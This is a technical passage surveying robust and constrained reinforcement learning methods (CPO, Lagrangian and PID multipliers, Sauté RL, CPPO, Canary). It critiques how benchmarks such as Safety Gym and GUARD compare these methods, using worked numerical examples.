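All these tests apply only to the environment in which they are run. Suppose the robot takes a shortcut past a hazard zone. In the simulator, it slips on 2% of crossings and then spends 150 steps in the zone, so the average cost is 3, within the limit of 5. If it slips on 4% of crossings on the real floor, the average cost is 6, which exceeds the limit. A larger batch or a better critic would not reveal this, because the simulator contains no information about the real floor.

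Robust constrained reinforcement learning plans for the worst case over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible transition probabilities:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_R(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_C(\pi, P) \le d.$$

If $\mathcal{P}$ includes slip rates from 1% to 5%, the shortcut has a worst-case average cost of 7.5, and the robot has to take a detour. The lowest reward and the highest cost may come from different members of $\mathcal{P}$, so the method can evaluate a policy against two environments that can't both be real. This makes it more cautious about reward than necessary.

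*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun et al., 2024) proposes robust constrained policy optimization (RCPO) for this problem. The paper presents RCPO as the first algorithm for large or continuous state spaces with guarantees on worst-case reward and constraint violation at each update.

Extending CPO's analysis to this problem is difficult because the worst environment can change whenever the policy does. A common simplification lets the adversary choose transition probabilities separately for each state and action. The worst-case future cost then satisfies a recursion,

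$$Q^{\mathcal{P}}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot|s,a)}\big[V^{\mathcal{P}}(s')\big],$$

where $V^{\mathcal{P}}(s)$ is the average of $Q^{\mathcal{P}}(s,a)$ over the current policy's actions. Let $A^{\mathcal{P}} = Q^{\mathcal{P}} - V^{\mathcal{P}}$, and let $P'$ be the worst environment for a new policy $\pi'$. Adding up the differences along an episode, as in CPO's identity, gives

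$$J_C^{\mathcal{P}}(\pi') \le J_C^{\mathcal{P}}(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi',P'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A^{\mathcal{P}}(s,a)\big],$$

where $J_C^{\mathcal{P}}$ is the worst-case average cost return. This is an inequality because $P'$ need not be the worst choice for the old policy's values, but the error is in the safe direction.

The states in this formula come from the new policy in its worst environment, while the recorded states come from the current policy in the simulator. A smaller trust region reduces the difference between the policies but not between the environments. If the robot spends 5% of its time near a blockage in the worst environment but only 1% in the simulator, a surrogate built on simulator data gives its behavior there a fifth of the correct weight. The surrogate's slope can then be wrong even for a tiny update, unlike in ordinary CPO. A robust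 method has to reweight the recorded states or collect data in environments close to the worst one.

The choice of $\mathcal{P}$ matters as much as the algorithm. Suppose the adversary may send the robot to the worst possible state with probability 1% at each step. Over a 500-step crossing, the probability that this happens at least once is 99.3%, so almost no policy could meet a tight limit. A range for a physical quantity, such as friction, is easier to justify. But friction stays the same throughout a crossing, so letting the adversary choose it separately at every step again makes the result too cautious.

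The user can test a finished policy without this simplification by running it in several simulators, each with a fixed friction value from the plausible range. If the policy completes 150 episodes without a violation at each of five values, the user can claim with 95% confidence that all five violation rates are below 2%. The five tests need no stricter threshold than a single test, because a policy with a violation rate of 2% or higher at any one value would pass the test at that value at most 5% of the time. The test covers only the five chosen values, so they should include both ends of the range and any value at which the robot is known to behave differently.

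## Testing whether these methods beat simpler ones

The theorems rule out very little in practice, so the case for CPO and its successors depends on experiments. Most of these were run by the developers of the method being tested, who also chose the tasks, the cost limit and the settings of the rival methods. Their results are more convincing when independent researchers reproduce them.

### CPO in Safety Gym

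The first large test of CPO against Lagrangian methods came in 2019, when Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym. They used 18 tasks in which a point robot, a car or a four-legged robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box among obstacles. Each step with an unsafe contact added 1 to the episode's cost, and the limit was an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. They trained each method with three seeds, for 10 million steps on the point robot and car and 100 million on the four-legged robot.

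The table gives reward as a share of unconstrained PPO's reward. "Excess" is the cost above the limit of 25, as a share of PPO's excess, so 0 means the method met it.

| Method | Reward, all tasks | Excess, all tasks | Reward, four-legged | Excess, four-legged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, unconstrained | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.51 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.07 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
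| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the cost limit, while CPO missed it by a wide margin. Ray and colleagues blamed CPO's approximation errors and noted that their result contradicts the original CPO paper. Bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the result, because Achiam led the work on CPO and was one of the three developers of Safety Gym. He later worked on Lagrangian methods with a PID-controlled multiplier.

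The test left out the learned failure predictor that CPO had used in most of its original experiments. Ray and colleagues also tuned all methods by hand and warned against reading the results as the best each could do. The Lagrangian methods gave up a lot of reward to keep cost low. On the four-legged robot they earned almost no reward, and their low cost there may partly reflect a robot that barely moved and so rarely hit anything.

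### GUARD and the conflicting results since

In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared eight methods: unconstrained TRPO, CPO, PCPO, two safety layers, and three methods that they group as Lagrangian (TRPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-FAC and TRPO-IPO). They belong to the group that developed SCPO but did not include it in the comparison, so GUARD is a reasonably neutral test of CPO against Lagrangian methods.

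All eight methods use TRPO's update and the same small network. The benchmark has 72 test suites, and its robots include drones, arms and walkers. Besides reaching goals, the robots push a ball, chase moving targets or defend an area. Some suites contain "ghosts", hazards that move toward the robot. The cost limit was zero throughout. The researchers tuned settings specific to each method, such as the multiplier's learning rate.

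On four suites chosen to cover simple and complex robots and easy and hard hazards, the Lagrangian methods had the lowest cost, followed by CPO and PCPO, then the safety layers. CPO earned about as much reward as unconstrained TRPO on every type of task, but it had trouble learning a safe policy when chasing targets and on robots above a certain complexity. The Lagrangian methods gave up reward on legged robots and learned little on robot arms, where the safety layers did well.

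Two of the comparisons isolate a single design choice:

- PCPO's projection step, its only difference from CPO, made the drone much safer but often led to slightly less safe behavior on other robots.
- TRPO-FAC, with its separate multiplier for each state, earned more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian but usually incurred more cost, especially with the swimmer and the four-legged ant.

In their overall summary, Zhao and colleagues write that the safety-layer methods reduce cost better than CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods, which contradicts the paper's own ranking on the four suites. The choice of robot probably explains much of the difference, since the simpler safety layer worked well on the drone and one of the arms but badly on the ant. The group averages also hide differences between methods. TRPO-IPO was the least safe of the three Lagrangian methods, so TRPO-Lagrangian was safer than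 its group's average suggests.

Other researchers have compared CPO with Lagrangian methods while using both as baselines for their own methods. They had little reason to favor either baseline, but also little reason to tune them carefully.

| Test | Tasks and seeds | Cost limit | Safer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, Safety Gym | 18 tasks, 3 seeds | 25 | Lagrangian |
| Kim and Oh, for TRC | 2 tasks, 5 seeds | Best of 5, 10 and 25 | CPO |
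| Liu and colleagues, for CVPO | 5 tasks, 10 seeds | Above zero | Lagrangian |
| Zhao and colleagues, for SCPO | 14 suites, 2 seeds | 0 | CPO, in most suites |
| Zhao and colleagues, GUARD | 4 of 72 suites | 0 | Lagrangian group |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, CPO exceeded the cost limit on the goal and button tasks. PPO-Lagrangian did better on cost but varied widely between runs and earned little reward.

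The last two rows are the most puzzling, because the same group got opposite results with the same cost limit. The multiplier's settings may explain this. In the SCPO experiments, Zhao and colleagues set its learning rate to 0.005. On the task with a point robot and eight hazards, TRPO-Lagrangian's final policy had an average cost of about 0.5 per episode. With plain gradient steps, a cost of that size raises the multiplier by only 0.0025 per update, or 0.25 over 100 updates. At that value, the penalty subtracts about 0.13 from a reward of 2.6. TRPO-Lagrangian's final cost on this task was only 5% below unconstrained TRPO's, as one would expect if the penalty was too weak for most of the run.

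On balance, Lagrangian methods did better in these tests at keeping average cost under a limit, while CPO did better at keeping reward high. The Lagrangian results depended much more on settings than CPO's did.

Neither Safety Gym nor GUARD includes SCPO, ASCPO, TRC, SDAC, CVaR-CPO, SRCPO, CVPO or Canary. Developers of rival methods have tested some of these. Kim and colleagues tested CVPO, and Tangri and Calliess tested CVaR-CPO.

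Users can also run their own comparison. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists CPO, PCPO, Lagrangian methods with a PID controller, and Sauté RL, all in one library. The PID and Sauté methods each come in PPO and TRPO versions, so users can compare CPO with a simpler way of handling cost while keeping TRPO as the underlying algorithm.

### Simpler methods that aim at the same limits

**A PID-controlled multiplier.** Let $e_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ be the excess over the limit at update $k$. The controller sets the multiplier to

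$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P e_k + K_I I_k + K_D \max(0,\, J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1}))\big), \qquad I_k = \max(0,\, I_{k-1} + e_k).$$

The ordinary Lagrangian method uses only the accumulated excess $I_k$. Suppose the limit is 25 and the average cost falls from 45 to 35 to 25 over three updates. With $K_I = 0.01$, the accumulated term alone gives multipliers of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so the penalty is still at its highest when the cost reaches the limit. Adding $K_P = 0.02$ gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The penalty then starts higher and falls as the cost approaches the limit, which makes overshooting less likely. The $K_D$ term adds to the penalty whenever the cost is rising, even before it reaches the limit.

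The controller works with any statistic the program can estimate. Replacing $J_C$ with the share of episodes whose cost exceeds $d$, with CVaR or with the expected highest cost gives a Lagrangian baseline to compare with Canary, TRC or SCPO, respectively. The penalty in the policy update must use the same statistic, or the multiplier will respond to one quantity while the policy reduces another.

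**CPPO.** Tangri and Calliess used CPPO to limit the CVaR of high costs, whereas the original version limits the tail of low rewards. CPPO was the only method they tuned by search. They tried at least 12 combinations of settings per task, starting with two or five seeds each, and reran the best ones with 30 seeds. On IcyLake, all 12 combinations had violation rates of 32% to 37%, and raising the multiplier to its cap made no difference. On EcoAnt, raising $K_P$ helped up to 600, but the violation rate there was still about twice the threshold, and values of 1,200 or more made training unstable.

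Tangri and Calliess conclude that poor tuning does not explain CPPO's failures. Their hyperparameter search supports this for the settings they varied, but they used the same small batch size throughout, and a method that learns from the worst 2% of episodes may need larger batches.

The search also shows a practical advantage of the trust-region methods. CPO, CVaR-CPO and Canary used the same trust-region radius of 0.01 on all three tasks, while the chosen $K_P$ was 600 on EcoAnt, 60 on PointGoal and 15 on IcyLake. One reason $K_P$ varied is that the multiplier converts cost into reward, so its best value depends on the units of both. Testing 12 combinations on EcoAnt with two seeds each takes 240 million steps, compared with 10 million for a single training run. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but on a real robot each trial would cause further violations.

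The names can cause confusion here. OmniSafe's "CPPOPID" is PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, which is a different method from the CVaR-based CPPO.

**Sauté RL** adds the remaining cost budget to the state. Without discounting, the robot starts with $z_0 = d$ and subtracts each cost as it occurs, $z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t$. The robot earns its usual reward while $z$ is not negative, but once the budget is overspent, it receives a fixed penalty of $-n$ at every step instead. For the five-step crossing with costs of 0, 3, 1, 8 and 5 and a budget of 10, the remaining budget after each step is 10, 7, 6, −2 and −7, so the robot receives the penalty for the last two steps. Any ordinary algorithm can learn from this reward without a multiplier or a cost critic.

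Sauté RL aims to limit every episode's total cost, which is stricter than limiting the average or the share of episodes over $d$. With a finite $n$, however, it enforces that limit only as far as the penalty outweighs the reward gained by exceeding it. Suppose a shortcut raises the reward from 15 to 20, but on 2% of crossings the robot gets stuck and spends 50 steps over budget. The expected penalty is $0.02 \times 50 \times n = n$, which is less than the reward gain of 5 at $n = 1$ but more than it at $n = 10$. The user therefore has to choose $n$ much as one chooses a fixed penalty.

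Canary's running total of past costs contains the same information as Sauté RL's remaining budget. Tangri and Calliess cite Sauté RL as a source for this kind of state but did not compare Canary with it. The comparison would be useful because Sauté RL can react to high early costs without estimating the tail of the cost distribution.

### How the original comparisons treated their rivals

The developers of each method ran all the comparisons in this table.

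| Method | Rivals | Seeds | Settings of the rivals | Cost signal given to the rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, WCSAC, PG-CVaR, CPPO | 5 | Best of three limits for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian | Same cost; CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian limited its mean |
| CVPO | CPO, TRPO- and PPO-Lagrangian, three off-policy PID-Lagrangian methods | 10 | Same network sizes; same cost-critic updates for off-policy methods | Same cost, same statistic |
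| SCPO | TRPO and seven constrained methods | 2 | Method-specific settings tuned by hand | Discounted total cost; SCPO used undiscounted increments |
| SDAC | CPO, off-policy TRC, WCSAC, CVPO | 5 | Same limit for every method | Same cost; CPO and CVPO limited its mean |
| SRCPO | Five constrained methods | 5 | Same CVaR constraint and the same inputs | Same cost, without the running total that CVaR-CPO's theory needs |
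| Canary | PPO, CPO, CPPO, CVaR-CPO | 30 | Search for CPPO only; CPO's defaults for CPO and CVaR-CPO | Indicator cost for CPO; original cost for the CVaR methods |

Two seeds are too few to show which of two methods is better on a single task. If the methods are equally good and each has two runs, the chance that both runs of a given method beat both runs of the other is 1 in 6. With five runs each, the chance that all five beat the other method's runs is 1 in 252. SCPO's lead on any one of its 14 suites might therefore be luck, though its lead across most of them is unlikely to be.

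Running more seeds does not correct for a badly configured comparison method, because every run uses the same settings. Zhao and colleagues write that they gave the other methods every advantage SCPO had, including an equivalent trust region. But the other methods did not get the increment cost, which is the main idea of the SCPO paper.

Canary's comparison is the most careful of the six. It uses the most seeds, and the search favored a rival over the new method. It also gave CPO a cost designed for the limit on violations, so CPO was not disadvantaged by constraining the wrong statistic.

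### The missing control

SCPO differs from TRPO-Lagrangian in two main ways. It charges increments of the highest cost instead of the total cost, and it puts the limit into the update as a constraint instead of using a multiplier. To separate these effects, an experiment needs all four combinations. The SCPO paper has three of them. These are the average episode costs for the point robot with eight hazards:

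| Update | Total cost | Increments |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.512 (TRPO-Lagrangian) | Missing |
| Constraint | 0.294 (CPO) | 0.143 (SCPO) |

If the increments reduced cost by the same proportion under both updates, the missing figure would be about 0.25. A result near 0.14 would mean that the increments are enough without the constrained update. If the cost stayed near 0.5, the increments would help only when combined with that update.

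The experiment is easy to set up with a wrapper around the environment:

1. Keep the highest cost so far, $M_t$, and add it to the robot's observation.
2. Return $\max(c_t - M_t, 0)$ as the cost.
3. Train TRPO-Lagrangian on this cost without discounting, and raise the multiplier while the average highest cost is above $w$.
4. Give its cost critic the same subsampling of zero targets that SCPO uses.
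5. Tune the multiplier's learning rate, and repeat the comparison at a positive limit.

The fifth step matters because the two costs define the same set of safe policies when the limit is zero. TRPO-Lagrangian also has a trust region, so testing whether the trust region itself helps requires another run with PPO-Lagrangian.

Zhao and colleagues scaled up TRPO-Lagrangian's penalty on the same task and concluded that adjusting the coefficient cannot make the method match SCPO. But they changed only the size of the penalty and still applied it to the total cost, so the missing combination remains untested.

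For the tail methods, Tangri and Calliess come closer to separating the effect of the constraint from that of the update. Their three trust-region methods use the same update and differ mainly in the constraint, so Canary's lower violation rates are fairly good evidence for Cantelli's condition as a constraint. CPPO and CVaR-CPO both limit CVaR but use different updates, and CVaR-CPO, the trust-region version, had fewer violations on all three tasks. This comparison isolates the effect of the update less well because CVaR-CPO also has a distributional critic. The experiments still lack a Lagrangian method with Cantelli's condition.

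Kim and Oh ran the same off-policy update with a limit on CVaR and with a limit on the mean, which provides another partial control. The CVaR limit led to fewer violations on some tasks, but it is also stricter at the same $d$, and any stricter limit should reduce violations.

**Tightening the mean limit.** The fairest test of a tail constraint is to lower a simpler method's mean limit until both methods have the same violation rate, then compare reward. Suppose a tail method earns 80 and exceeds a cost of 100 on 2% of episodes. PPO-Lagrangian might produce these results:

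| Mean limit | Episodes over 100 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 110 |
| 60 | 5% | 95 |
| 45 | 2% | 85 |

PPO-Lagrangian looks unsafe when it is compared with the tail method at the same nominal limit of 100. When the two have the same violation rate, PPO-Lagrangian gets more reward, so the tail method's added complexity brings no benefit in this comparison.

The result could instead show that a tail constraint is worth having. Policy A, which gets stuck on one crossing in ten, has a mean cost of 19. It can meet a mean limit of 15 by reducing its cost on ordinary crossings from 10 to about 5.6, while getting stuck as often as before. The lower mean limit then reduces reward without removing any of the bad episodes.

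Kim and Oh ran a rough version of this test in the TRC paper by trying several mean limits for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. But the methods' violation rates differ in the reported results, so the difference in reward is hard to interpret. Canary usually stays well below the violation rate that the user allows, so a fair comparison would also loosen its $\alpha$ until its actual rate reached 2%.

### Choices that can reverse a ranking

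In Safety Gym, CPO earns more reward than both Lagrangian methods but also incurs more cost, so which method is better depends on how the two are weighed. Ray and colleagues ranked every method that breaks the cost limit below every method that meets it. That suits a strict limit, but with a limit of 25, it also ranks a robot that stands still above one that does the job at a cost of 26.

Kim and Oh's score, reward divided by one plus the number of violations, has the opposite problem because it doesn't depend on the limit. With a limit of 25, an episode with a reward of 20 and 20 violations scores 0.95, while one with a reward of 4 and 2 violations scores 1.33. Both are within the limit, but the one with a fifth of the reward scores higher.

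The cost rate, which averages cost over all training steps, suits a robot that learns in the real world. But if episodes have the same length, a method whose episode cost swings between 0 and 50 can have the same cost rate as one whose episode cost stays at 25. When episode lengths differ, the cost rate and the cost per episode can lead to different conclusions, as they did for SCPO's humanoid.

In Safety Gym, CPO's normalized excess cost was 0.76 on the easier tasks and 0.43 on the harder ones, which makes it look safer where there are more hazards. Normalization can produce this effect by itself, because it divides CPO's excess over the cost limit by PPO's. With a limit of 25, if PPO's cost is 55 and CPO's is 48 on an easy task, CPO's normalized excess is $23/30 = 0.77$. If their costs are 200 and 100 on a hard task, it is $75/175 = 0.43$, although CPO is now 75 over the limit instead of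 23.

GUARD scores each method by dividing its reward by TRPO's, after shifting all rewards upward if any are negative. Suppose TRPO earns 10 and a second method earns 5, for a score of 0.5. If a third method earns −10, the shift adds about 10 to every reward, and the second method's score rises to about 0.75 even though its behavior has not changed. GUARD also caps scores at 1, so a method that earns more than TRPO scores no higher than TRPO.

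When the cost limit is zero, any cost is a violation, and the comparison mostly measures how quickly each method reduces cost. When the limit is positive, a good method uses the permitted cost to earn more reward. Suppose one method ends with a cost of 0.1 and a reward of 10, and another with a cost of 20 and a reward of 18. The first is better at a limit of 0 and the second at a limit of 25.

The zero limit also changes how a Lagrangian method works. Cost can't be negative, so it can't fall below the limit, and the ordinary multiplier can only rise or stay where it is. The method becomes a penalty that grows as long as the robot incurs any cost, and the penalty's final strength depends on the learning rate and the length of the run. GUARD and the SCPO experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well a multiplier settles at a limit like 25.

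Training length affects the comparison because a Lagrangian method's multiplier keeps growing, so the method can look unsafe after a short run and too cautious after a long one. SCPO's results on the simpler robots come from 6 million training steps, and running TRPO-Lagrangian for longer could lower its cost further.

A short training run can also understate the reward that constrained methods eventually reach. Tangri and Calliess trained on PointGoal for 2 million steps, a fifth of the number Safety Gym used for its point robot, and the constrained methods got far less reward than unconstrained PPO. Part of that gap may be due to the safety constraints, and part to robots that were still learning to reach the goal. A longer run would separate the two effects and could change how the constrained methods rank.

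### Outside simulated robots

Kim and Oh's tests on the Jackal are real-world evidence for TRC, but they were small. If CPO and TRC were equally likely to collide, all four observed collisions would happen under CPO about 4% of the time by chance. The tests also had no Lagrangian version of TRC's CVaR limit that completed the task, so they can't separate the effect of the limit from the effect of TRC's update on a real machine.

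*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* applies spectral risk control to training language models on human feedback. Each response counts as an episode, and a limit on average harm can still allow a few very harmful responses. Such work can support the choice of a tail limit, but it supports CPO's trust-region update only if it also compares that update with a simpler one under the same limit.
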